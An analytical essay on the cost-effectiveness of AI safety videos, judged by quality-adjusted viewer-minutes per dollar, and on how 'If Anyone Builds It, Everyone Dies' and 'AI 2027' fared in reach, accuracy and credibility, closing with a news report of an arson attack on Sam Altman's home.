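In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter of ControlAI, drafted an amendment with the group's input that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It would also require a report covering superintelligence as a possible cause of such emergencies. Because ControlAI's part in the wording is on record, the amendment is better evidence of the group's influence than a signature or a citation. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by the time of the evaluation in May.

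## Estimates of watching time per dollar

Donors who pay for both briefings and videos want to compare them on one scale. *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Marcus Abramovitch, 2025) gives the main public estimate for videos. Abramovitch worked with Austin Chen of Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects. Videos on AI safety had been among Manifund's most popular projects, and Chen wanted to know what they achieved before backing more of them.

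They modeled their estimates on GiveWell, which recommends health charities and publishes its spreadsheets so that donors can change any assumption they disagree with. Health evaluators often divide the healthy years of life a charity adds by the money it spends. Abramovitch instead divides quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVMs) by money spent. Unlike a healthy year, a minute of YouTube usually isn't valuable in itself. A commenter on the forum version, *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, compared measuring QAVMs to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the cases of malaria it prevents.

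### How the score works

A channel's score is:

QAVMs per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment) ÷ cost

| Factor | Meaning | Usual range | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views and length | How often people started each video, and how many minutes it lasts | Any | YouTube's records |
| Share watched | The average fraction of a video that people watch | 0 to 1 | Creators' records, or an assumed 33% |
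| Audience | The value of reaching these viewers, where a random person counts as 1 | 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 | Judgement |
| Fidelity | The value of a minute of this video, where an average minute of Robert Miles's AI safety videos counts as 1 | 0.01 to 10 | Judgement |
| Alignment | How close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread | −1 to 1 | Judgement |
| Cost | Money spent plus the value of unpaid work, minus the channel's revenue | Any | Grant records, creators' figures and estimates |

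Abramovitch would give an audience weight of 0 to someone who dies alone straight after watching, and perhaps a billion to an audience of just the US president. His fidelity weight covers both how important a message is and how well it gets across. An evaluator who would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles's videos gives that video a weight of 0.5.

The alignment score depends entirely on the evaluator's values. Someone who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give that message a 1, "pause AI" a 0.5 and "build AI as fast as possible" a −1. An investor in AI companies might roughly reverse these scores, and a video about careers in safety would then get a negative score from the same viewing data.

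Even the viewing data include some guesswork. Abramovitch first assumed that people watched half of each video on Drew Spartz's channel, until Spartz told him that 30% to 35% was more realistic and sent his records. Abramovitch used 33% for creators who didn't send records. That may be far too high for podcasts. Michaël Trazzi, who makes podcasts and short clips about AI safety, said that people watched on average only 12% of his most popular episodes, so assuming 33% would put their watching time at nearly three times the real figure.

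Errors in the three quality weights also multiply. If each weight could be double or half what it should be, the score could be up to eight times too high or too low.

### Robert Miles's channel

Miles has made videos about AI safety for about ten years. Abramovitch estimated that people had watched them for 31.6 million minutes and that they had cost $1 million to make, or $100,000 a year, which works out to 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar.

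Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers an audience weight of 12. The fidelity weight is 1 by definition, because Miles's videos set the standard. If the alignment weight is also 1, his score is 31.6 × 12, or about 379 QAVMs per dollar. With an audience weight of 4, the weight Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, a channel that makes animated explainers, Miles's score drops to about 126. Abramovitch says good channels get between 150 and 300, so changing the audience weight alone moves Miles from well above that range to below it.

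The 12 came largely from an informal poll. Abramovitch asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked. Four of the people he asked were acquaintances working in AI safety, and he met most of the others at a social evening or at Mox, a San Francisco workspace. Everyone named Miles first, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

In the forum discussion, Trazzi objected that Miles was bound to come first because he was the earliest and, for years, almost the only person who fitted the description. Abramovitch accepted that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety. The poll is also weak evidence about Miles's typical viewer, because it measures whether people near the field know him. If 500 researchers and 999,500 other people had watched Miles, every researcher in a poll might name him, but only one viewer in 2,000 would be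 a researcher.

A better reason to give Miles's audience a high weight is that many of his viewers found him through Computerphile, a computer science channel, so they are probably more technical than most. Abramovitch also considered using income as a rough guide, which would give the average American a weight of about 7. A weight of 12 isn't excessive by that standard, but income is a poor guide to who might help with AI safety, and Abramovitch would rather reach a poor computer science student at MIT than a property developer in Miami.

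Miles then corrected the data. His channel's records showed 46.4 million minutes, and he thought he had received only about $300,000 in grants, a figure he got from an AI research tool because he hadn't kept track. He also pointed out that the estimate left out his appearances on Computerphile, which added perhaps 97 million minutes. The table shows how much these choices change the estimate before any quality weighting.

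| Viewing included | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate, 31.6 million minutes | $1 million | 32 |
| Miles's channel records, 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 |
| Miles's channel records, 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 |
| Channel records plus Computerphile, 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

The last row overstates watching time per dollar, because it counts Computerphile's viewers but not whatever Computerphile spent on the videos. The $300,000 also leaves out the years when Miles funded himself, though some of the grant money went to projects other than videos. The second row is probably the fairest estimate, since it uses real viewing records and includes his time in the cost, although the $1 million is a round guess.

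### Trazzi's TikTok clips

Trazzi had the most detailed complaint about his own score. Abramovitch had asked him for viewer-minutes but received view counts, and so estimated the minutes from the average length of the clips. TikTok doesn't make total watching time easy to find, so Trazzi later added it up by hand. He got 4.15 million minutes between 15 June and 10 September 2025, which he said raised the result from 18 viewer-minutes per dollar to 160.

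The two also disagreed about the cost. Trazzi counted $8,000, for the four weeks he had spent on a Manifund grant at $2,000 a week. Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks since the first clip at the same rate, or $26,000. He counted unpaid work as a cost for every creator, because otherwise people could improve their scores for a while by not paying themselves. He was right, at least for the 4.15 million minutes, because they came from the whole period, and dividing them by four weeks' pay would leave out the cost of the other nine weeks.

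Abramovitch and Trazzi were even further apart on quality weights. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1. Trazzi first proposed about 2, then halved it after a commenter doubted that people scrolling through TikTok watch very attentively. His final weights were 3 for audience, 0.45 for fidelity and 0.75 for alignment, which multiply to about 1.

| QAVMs per dollar for 4.15 million minutes | Cost of $26,000 | Cost of $8,000 |
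|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's weight of 0.1 | 16 | 52 |
| Trazzi's weight of about 1 | 160 | 519 |

Even with the minutes corrected, two well-informed people could disagree by a factor of more than 30, mostly because of the quality weights.

In *Why I'm Posting AI Safety Related Clips On TikTok*, Trazzi argued that long YouTube videos miss the younger people who get their information from TikTok. Figures he later gave in the dispute showed that 88% of his TikTok audience was over 25 and 61% was over 35. He cited them as evidence that his viewers were more valuable than Abramovitch assumed. That may be true, but the figures weaken the case for using TikTok to reach students.

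### Expensive channels and profitable ones

Rational Animations had the most views in Abramovitch's ranking but came eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million, which Abramovitch said was more than all the others combined. Trazzi thought the result was unfair to one of the best-made channels on the list and blamed the low audience weight, but the channel was also eighth in unweighted minutes per dollar.

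High budgets may still be worthwhile. Chen had expected many cheap videos to be the best value, but changed his mind after seeing AI in Context, a channel that spent more than $100,000 on one video and still scored well. Lucia, another commenter, pointed out that expensive videos can also attract viewers for years after the spending ends. A score calculated at one moment therefore undervalues a recent video that people will keep watching.

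Revenue can also distort the scores. Abramovitch subtracts a channel's earnings from its costs, which makes sense for a donor because a channel that covers most of its own costs needs less money. The podcast Cognitive Revolution cost an estimated $750,000 and earned $500,000, so the subtraction reduced its cost to $250,000 and tripled its score. Earnings of $700,000 would have multiplied the score by 15 instead of 3, and earnings of $750,000 would have made the formula divide by zero. Abramovitch admits that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas.

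His main finding was that the best value came from creators who earn money from their videos, such as Spartz and Cognitive Revolution, and from well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. The subtraction helps explain why the creators who earn money did well. It isn't the whole reason for Spartz's result, since his videos also did well when Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels by views per dollar.

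### Comparisons with advertising

To judge whether 150 to 300 QAVMs per dollar is a lot, Abramovitch worked out what the same dollar could buy elsewhere:

| Way to buy attention | Calculation | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Pay people an average world income to watch | 60 minutes for $6 | 10 |
| Promote a video on YouTube | 15 seconds for 3 cents | About 8 |
| Buy a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement | 60 million minutes for $8 million | About 8 |

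Abramovitch gives the Super Bowl audience a weight of 3 because most of it is American, which raises its score to about 24 QAVMs. None of these figures includes the cost of making the advertisement.

The estimate of 150 to 300 includes quality weights and the estimate of 8 doesn't, so comparing them directly would be misleading. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* uses a figure of about 120 unweighted viewer-minutes per dollar to argue for training new creators. At that rate, a dollar spent on the videos buys roughly 12 to 15 times as much attention as a dollar spent on the advertisements or the wages. Miles's channel, at 32 to 46 minutes per dollar, buys about four to six times as much as the advertisements. AI safety videos therefore look cheaper per minute than advertising, though by an uncertain amount.

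The minutes are probably better too, since people chose to watch most of the videos. But some of the podcasts on the list buy views. Trazzi pointed out that if nearly all of a podcast's views come from advertisements, its score only reflects the price of advertising. Abramovitch replied that he had counted advertising as a cost, and that paying to distribute a good video can be sensible. Both are right, but a funder needs to know which views a channel bought, because those viewers may never come back.

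80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs AI in Context, says it cut its spending on digital advertisements and YouTube sponsorships after an internal analysis of their impact. It made the cuts at about the time it launched its own video programme.

### One hit and the next video

Abramovitch measured average value, which is a channel's total results divided by its total spending. A donor needs to know the marginal value, which is what the next dollar will add. The two can be very different, and AI in Context offers a rare chance to compare them.

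AI in Context's first long video, about the scenario *AI 2027*, came out in the summer of 2025. Its second was about the day Elon Musk's chatbot Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler". 80,000 Hours compared the two in December 2025 in *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context's first two videos*, and the last row of the table is derived from the figures in that retrospective.

| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
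|---|---|---|
| Total cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| Viewer-minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The same people made both videos in a similar way, and the second held viewers' attention for longer, but it produced less than a third as much watching time per dollar. The first video had been out for three months longer, though the team says views of both had largely tailed off. A donor who relied on the first result would have expected nearly four times as much from the second as it delivered. In the forum discussion of Abramovitch's estimate, a member of the team had warned that people should expect the next video to do worse after such a big hit.

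The team's first video was superb value, but it could easily have been terrible value. Its makers couldn't predict how many people would watch, and they had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. At the average watching time the video achieved, 50,000 views would have come to about three viewer-minutes per dollar, far fewer than a Super Bowl advertisement gets.

Abramovitch's ranking includes only channels that survived long enough for him to find them, which matters for donors who fund beginners. One commenter noted that an estimate for video-making in general would have to include failed efforts. The host of the podcast Doom Debates made the opposite complaint, that the method undervalues new shows that might grow. Abramovitch refused to count future growth because every creator would argue that theirs will be large. As a compromise, Dickens suggested trusting a channel's average more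 when it has many videos behind it. By that standard, Miles's record is a much better guide to his next video than one hit is to the next video from AI in Context.

### What an hour of watching is worth

80,000 Hours estimates that an hour of watching cost $0.11 for the first video and $0.39 for the second, although its totals for the second give about $0.42. These figures are far below the $18 per hour that a commenter on the forum copy of the *80,000 Hours review* calculated by dividing the organisation's total costs for 2024 by the hours people spent with its material.

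However, the retrospective estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much as an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. Video viewers are less likely to be people the organisation wants to reach, and they are less attentive. But most of them would never have found the website.

At the optimistic end of that range, the equivalent of an hour's reading cost $0.33 for the first video and $1.17 for the second. At the pessimistic end, it cost $33 and $117. 80,000 Hours says that even its pessimistic figure compares well with other programmes it considers worthwhile, but both pessimistic prices are above the $18 average, which includes work such as headhunting that isn't meant to produce reading time. The case for the videos is strong if an hour of watching is worth a twentieth of an hour of reading, but doubtful if it is worth a three-hundredth.

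When 80,000 Hours announced its second video in *The day Elon Musk's AI became a Nazi and what it means*, it said it still needed to work out the value of each view. A reader later asked what the team was evaluating the videos for, and the team replied that it had no final measure yet and "we don't know how much impact we're having". Most people who make such videos probably don't know how much impact they're having either.

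### Long videos and short clips

The formula multiplies views by minutes, so it gives the hundredth minute the same value as the first. In the forum discussion, Dickens argued that the hundredth minute probably matters far less for any one viewer.

One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than four million watch an hour-long, in-depth video. The formula scores the longer video higher, because 240 million minutes is more than 200 million. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice but was fairly sure he would take five or six million hour-long viewings over the 100 million short ones. His preference suggests that an hour-long viewing is worth about 20 short ones, while his formula makes it worth 30.

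Dickens thought the value of a viewing might grow with the logarithm of its length. Adding one minute to each length, so that very short viewings don't get a negative value, makes an hour-long viewing worth about 3.7 two-minute viewings (log 61 / log 3). The four million long viewings would then be worth about as much as 15 million short ones, and the introduction would be worth much more than the alternative.

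The choice of measure changes the ranking. When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, compared with 36 for AI in Context, 35 for Spartz and 7 for Miles. The Future of Life Institute's podcast also had 35, but that figure mistakenly used the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel. Trazzi counted about one million for the podcast itself, which would reduce its result to about two views per dollar.

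Abramovitch's best argument for long videos is that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute clip. He thinks a major career change often takes one to three years of engagement with the ideas. Another commenter replied that hardly anyone acts on a 30-minute video either, and that short clips are useful because they lead recommendation systems to show people more on the subject. Neither offered data on what viewers did after watching.

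Advertising prices offer a little evidence about how a video's value changes with its length. Spartz said YouTube paid him about $7 per thousand views for a 40-minute video and $4 for a 10-minute one. He also said that views of short clips earn 10 to 100 times less than views of long videos. Advertisers evidently value a view of a long video more, but the value doesn't seem to rise in proportion to length. However, these prices also depend on how likely viewers are to buy things and how many advertisements YouTube chooses to show. An experimenter could test the question directly by randomly assigning people to watch 2, 10 or 60 minutes of video on AI risk, then asking a month later what they remember and what they have done about it.

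### Minutes, changed minds and emails

The most basic objection is that minutes watched don't measure understanding or action. The filmmaker Martin Percy thought the estimate should be called the cost per view of AI safety YouTubers, because YouTube was built for advertisers and doesn't record whether viewers learn anything. Percy makes interactive videos, so he has an interest in making this criticism, but he is right about YouTube's data.

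Abramovitch agreed that minutes are only a rough stand-in, and said he really wanted to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to governments. In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi (2025) replied that evaluators should then count actions. His example was Siliconversations, a small channel that wasn't on Abramovitch's list. In May 2025 it released a video devoted almost entirely to getting viewers to email their representatives, using a tool made by ControlAI. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or roughly one per 40 views.

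By contrast, Trazzi had heard from people involved that a joint video by ControlAI and Rational Animations produced many fewer emails, although it had 1.4 million views. If it produced fewer than 2,000, that is less than one email per 700 views. The difference probably comes more from the request than the channel, since Siliconversations made the email the whole point of its video. The two channels' viewers may also have been different, and one keen viewer can send several emails.

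To reflect this, Trazzi would replace minutes with the number of actions per view:

Quality-adjusted views = views × audience × fidelity × alignment × actions per view

This is an improvement if the aim is to produce emails, but the emails are themselves a means of winning politicians' support. In ControlAI's British campaign, it took at least 1,000 emails to win one politician's signature, so 2,000 emails might win two at most. A formula that counts clicks also leaves out a student who changes career three years later, as Trazzi acknowledged.

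He also suggested two more weights, one for neglected kinds of video and one for originality. Weighting for originality is sensible, because someone who has watched four videos about *AI 2027* will learn little from a fifth. *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd with about 500,000 views, is a better example of an original work. But each extra weight requires another judgement, and if five weights could each be double or half the right value, the result could be 32 times too high or too low.

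The Existential Risk Observatory, which places articles about AI risk in newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure changed minds instead of watching time. Its founder told the forum that 22% of readers in its surveys changed their minds and continued to see AI as an existential risk. From this the group estimated that it had persuaded about 1.8 million people. The group did survey readers about their beliefs, but its estimate implies more than eight million readers, and the founder said the view counts came mostly from circulation figures and might be too high. Circulation figures include many people who buy a newspaper but don't read the article about AI.

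Measuring watching time can also overlook a video's effect on a few powerful people. In a report to Manifund, Trazzi describes a documentary that cost about $13,500 and had 2,600 hours of watching time. That is about 12 minutes per dollar, barely better than buying advertisements. He thinks its main effect was that a couple of weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would pause if everyone else did. Trazzi's friends at the company had sent him comments about the video. If he is right, the documentary may be among the best-value AI safety videos. But he has no evidence that Hassabis saw it, and a journalist might have asked Hassabis the same question anyway.

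An evaluator could in theory account for Hassabis as a viewer by raising the audience weight, which has no upper limit. In practice this would be difficult because the evaluator would need to know who was watching, and YouTube doesn't provide viewers' names.

### Why there are few other estimates

Just before Abramovitch published his results, Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had compared AI safety charities in this way. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, explained that such estimates are rare because the field changes so fast that they soon go out of date, and because relatively few donors would use them. Chen added that AI safety is a small community, and that publishing criticism of people one knows takes a thick skin.

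An employee of Longview Philanthropy said it uses cost-effectiveness estimates when advising large donors. Chen thought funders such as Longview and Open Philanthropy had little reason to publish theirs. There may therefore be better estimates for AI safety videos that creators and small donors never see.

Abramovitch had planned to extend his method to podcasts, books and articles, and eventually to research and policy work. When a reader asked in April 2026 whether Manifund had published anything, Chen pointed to the YouTube estimate and said nothing similar was coming. The figure of 120 minutes per dollar that Mox used for its fellowship therefore came from a first attempt, whose author had said it shouldn't cause large shifts in funding.

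### Accuracy and later trust

No factor in the formula directly measures whether a video is accurate. Fidelity comes closest, but it measures how well the intended message gets across, so a false message can score as high as a true one. An evaluator can lower the alignment weight to penalise a falsehood, but that weight is defined in terms of the evaluator's preferred message, which may itself be exaggerated.

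If a misleading title triples the minutes people spend on a video, and the weights and cost stay the same, the score also triples. To cancel the gain, the evaluator would have to notice the exaggeration and cut one of the weights to a third of its value. The exaggeration in Spartz's "murder" title, for example, would be easy to miss because the detail behind it was real.

The score also leaves out any later loss of trust. A donor who rewarded creators by QAVMs per dollar could therefore end up paying for work that reduces public trust in everyone who warns about AI.

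A commenter on the 80,000 Hours retrospective complained that the *AI 2027* video didn't make clear how much the scenario depends on its authors' guesses. The 84 million minutes people spent watching the video count the same whether or not that complaint is fair.

Trazzi's own early list of criteria included accuracy, and he told readers of *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* that Abramovitch's three weights captured many of the same things. The weights could capture accuracy if evaluators agreed to use them that way. It would be more reliable to ask viewers a few factual questions a month after watching and multiply the minutes watched by the share who answer correctly.

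In a proposal on Manifund, researchers would hold small watch parties in Berkeley, while experts and other raters judged how accurate each video's message was and how deeply viewers thought about it. The researchers would use the results to improve the QAVM, which would include accuracy for the first time. However, people who spend an evening in Berkeley watching AI safety videos are probably more like the 50 people in Abramovitch's poll than like the millions who watched *AI 2027* at home.

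## Case histories: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and AI 2027

Viewer-minutes don't measure later trust, but two works from 2025 let us track reach, accuracy and credibility for a year or more. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman in 2027. In September, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states its claim without qualification.

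### How far the book reached

Soares wrote in *Eliezer and I wrote a book* that the aim was to bring the conversation "into the mainstream". The book reached number seven on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and number eight on the hardcover nonfiction list, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, an early enthusiast, reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it reached number eight in Apple's nonfiction chart and number two in Britain. The publisher's description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) says that the New Yorker and the Guardian chose it as one of the best books of the year.

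These are good results, but a ranking only compares a book with whatever else sold that week. Soares had asked supporters to preorder because preorders count towards first-week sales, and at one point before publication they had ordered about 5,000 copies. The ranking partly reflects how well supporters organised. Even a bestseller usually has a small audience compared with a popular video. But books also get reviewed, and many people who haven't read this one will have seen its title.

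*New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists scientists and academics who backed the book despite its alarming title, and the list's author admits to having underestimated how many would do so publicly. The list doesn't show how many people declined.

### Whether the argument supports the title

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* agreed that its authors were sincere but disagreed about almost everything else. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* said the book's title was "neither hyperbole nor metaphor". Transformer's *Book Review* said the book should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Kraus (2025) stated his main reservation in his headline, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

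Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that anyone who saw the book's title would expect it to be full of evidence. They have a stake, since critics say their work endangers the world. But *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar complaint, though its author had looked forward to the book and hoped it would clearly explain why experts worry.

The most useful criticism comes from Collier, who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. *More Was Possible* concentrates on fast takeoff, the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it in a short time. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity "only gets one shot" at controlling a superintelligence, and that engineers almost never solve a hard problem without learning from failed attempts. Collier replies that the one-shot claim holds only if the dangerous system is very different from everything before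 it, and that if AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems and correct their mistakes. She found two sentences on fast takeoff in the book's introduction and no defence of it anywhere.

In response to an earlier version of the essay, Yudkowsky said his arguments don't depend on fast takeoff. Collier disagreed, and she seems to be right on the narrow question of certainty. Gradual progress could still end in extinction, but it would give people warnings and second chances, which makes "everyone dies" much harder to defend as a near-certainty.

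Collier also noticed that Yudkowsky has kept his conclusion but dropped his original reasons for it. The book argues that AI systems will have alien values because engineers grow them through training instead of writing them by hand. In 2006 Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion while assuming that engineers would write them by hand. The danger may not depend on how people build AI, but in that case the chapter on how people build it adds less support than it appears to.

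After a defender of the book published *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded in the comments that she had chosen the most extreme wording for one of the charges in her review and that it was inaccurate. She stood by the weaker claim that the book's scenario needs a radical break between the first human-level AI and earlier systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their bluntness as honesty. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, MIRI's more moderate allies are just as sincere, and each side also thinks its own message is better public relations. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalled that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but pointed out that someone who repeatedly predicts doom can still be right. That is true, but a failed prediction is a reason to give less weight to the next confident one.

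### Allies who reject the confidence

Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, both recommended the book to general readers, though they were much less certain of its main claim than Yudkowsky and Soares are. Collier thinks other supporters were tempted to do the same because they felt that anything that draws attention to AI risk is good. She objects that differences in the details lead to different policies. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best 2024 AI chips without international monitoring. That makes sense if extinction is nearly certain, but it is much harder to justify if AI can be studied and corrected as it improves.

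*A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* responds to the philosopher William MacAskill, another critic of the book who worries about AI. It argues that optimism requires several things to be true at once, and that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in all of them, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book doesn't argue for a 10% chance, so he hadn't been arguing against one.

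Both sides have a point, because confidence in either direction is hard to justify when it rests on a long argument. If safety depends on five independent claims and an optimist is 98% sure of each, the optimist should be only about 90% sure of safety (0.98⁵), which leaves a risk far too high to ignore. If the case for certain extinction also has five independent steps and a pessimist is 90% sure of each, the pessimist should be only about 59% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁵).

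The episode therefore had a mixed effect on credibility, at least among reviewers. Sympathetic readers still recommended the book despite its blunt title, but the title gave people who agreed that AI is dangerous a claim to dispute. Allies spent much of their discussion on whether extinction is certain, when they could have been explaining why it is possible.

### A scenario with a year in its title

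*AI 2027* sounds more hedged when one of its authors explains it. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says a vague story is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if any particular story is unlikely. He and his co-authors wanted theirs to be as plausible as that level of detail allowed.

The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. When he began the first draft in January 2024, his median was 2027, meaning he saw a 50% chance of AGI by then. By publication his median was 2028, but changing the near-final draft would have taken a lot of work, and 2027 was still roughly the mode, the single most likely year.

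The mode of a forecast can come before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 16% in 2028, and smaller chances in each later year. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the median is 2028, when the running total passes 50%. The forecaster can honestly write a story about 2027, but very few people who see the title will guess that the year has an 80% chance of being wrong.

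AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo's organisation, gives the AGI medians of the two main forecasters:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median was always later than 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* announced the scenario with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so the hedge was public from the first day, but it was not in the scenario's title.

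Most press coverage repeated the year 2027 but left out the uncertainty attached to it. Inc's headline was "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027—Now He's Changing His Timeline", and the Guardian reported that an expert had pushed back the timeline for humanity's possible destruction. The AI Futures Project objected that it had never been confident about 2027, and that several articles had compared its old most likely year with a new median. For Kokotajlo's forecasts, that comparison gives a shift of about three and a half years, but his median moved by about two and a half.

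The organisation accepted part of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword explaining its uncertainty. This should help people who open the website, but not those who know only the title.

One veteran of the field complained that the title "AI 2027" traded credibility in 2027 for short-term attention. Kokotajlo replied that he would probably have changed it if the critic had objected before publication. In hindsight, he thought only one of his other favourites, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Lifland said the team hadn't explicitly considered how well the title would spread. Others defended the year, arguing that a forecaster who sees a serious chance of disaster very soon should warn people, even if the chance is below 50%.

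### Errors in the model and a self-assessment

AI 2027 came with a mathematical model of how soon AI might take over coding. A critic who writes as titotal found mistakes in it. The authors agreed that a graph they had posted didn't represent a typical run of the model, apologised, and dropped one of their reasons for expecting progress to accelerate.

The AI 2027 forecast depends heavily on how quickly AI progress is assumed to accelerate. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete doubles in six months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is 6 / (1 − 0.9), or 60 months, so the model predicts unlimited ability within five years. If each doubling takes only 5% less time, the total is 120 months, or ten years. Few people have a strong opinion on whether the right figure is 5% or 10%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*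 (2026) acknowledges that disagreement about this acceleration can produce vastly different predictions, and it gives more weight than before to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

In early 2026 they also marked their own predictions. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, and judged most of the unmeasured predictions to be on schedule. Three of the results show how uneven the record was:

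| Prediction | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The scenario's explosive phase begins about 21 months after publication and ends after about 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, which moves it from the calendar year 2027 to late 2027 through mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors expected it to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

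The single figure depends on a lot of judgement. The authors averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 concerned computing power, and the authors reasonably didn't want one subject to dominate. The faulty graph also affected the marks. One measure of coding ability was growing at 66% of the pace in the original graph but 104% of the pace in the corrected version, so a critic and a supporter could both quote the authors accurately while giving different figures.

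By July 2026 the authors estimated the overall pace at about 75%, and their August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. Some of that improvement came from removing old predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, one of which was the bad miss on SWE-bench. Removing outdated predictions is defensible when the aim is to forecast the next few years, but an assessment of the authors' record should include the misses.

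The August update also listed errors unrelated to speed. The scenario predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened. The largest error was about how important the public would consider AI, which had not increased in the survey the authors used. They wondered whether they had picked a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. But Gallup's polls showed much the same result as the survey, so the survey may have been right.

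None of this tests the warning about extinction, which could be wrong even if every revenue forecast is right. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that revenue and benchmark forecasts are graded rigorously, but nobody can grade claims about whether an AI system shares human goals until something goes badly wrong.

### How people received the revisions

Readers who followed the details mostly approved. Commenters thanked the AI Futures Project for updating on new evidence, and *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* praised titotal's work and presented the exchange as how a model improves. These people had chosen to read long posts about forecasting, often on the authors' own site, so they probably already valued revision.

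The revisions could be confusing. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors had to explain that a very low score for AI's effect on research productivity mainly reflected a revised estimate of the starting level, and apologised if this hadn't been clear. The original estimate had been too high partly because the scenario came out before a trial which found that early-2025 AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

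To people who saw only the news, the same honesty looked like a retreat. One worried supporter predicted that after 2027 many people would say the "tech-bro idiots" are always wrong. The full history, which doesn't fit in a headline about a delay, is more favourable to Kokotajlo. His median moved from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in late 2022, then back to 2030, and by August 2026 the group's forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

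Publicly revising the forecast therefore seems to have gained trust among specialists and attentive readers and probably lost some among casual readers, though nobody measured either effect. Research on false alarms suggests that stating a probability can protect a forecaster's credibility, but most casual readers will remember only the predicted year.

The AI 2027 forecasters have also clarified that their forecasts now describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. This makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to check, because if governments or companies slow development, the late arrival of the predicted AI won't show that the forecasters were wrong. Sceptics have made dated predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts nothing particularly scary by the end of 2027 and no meaningful self-improvement by AI.

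### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody was hurt. Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that prosecutors charged a Texas man with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. They also report that officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors.

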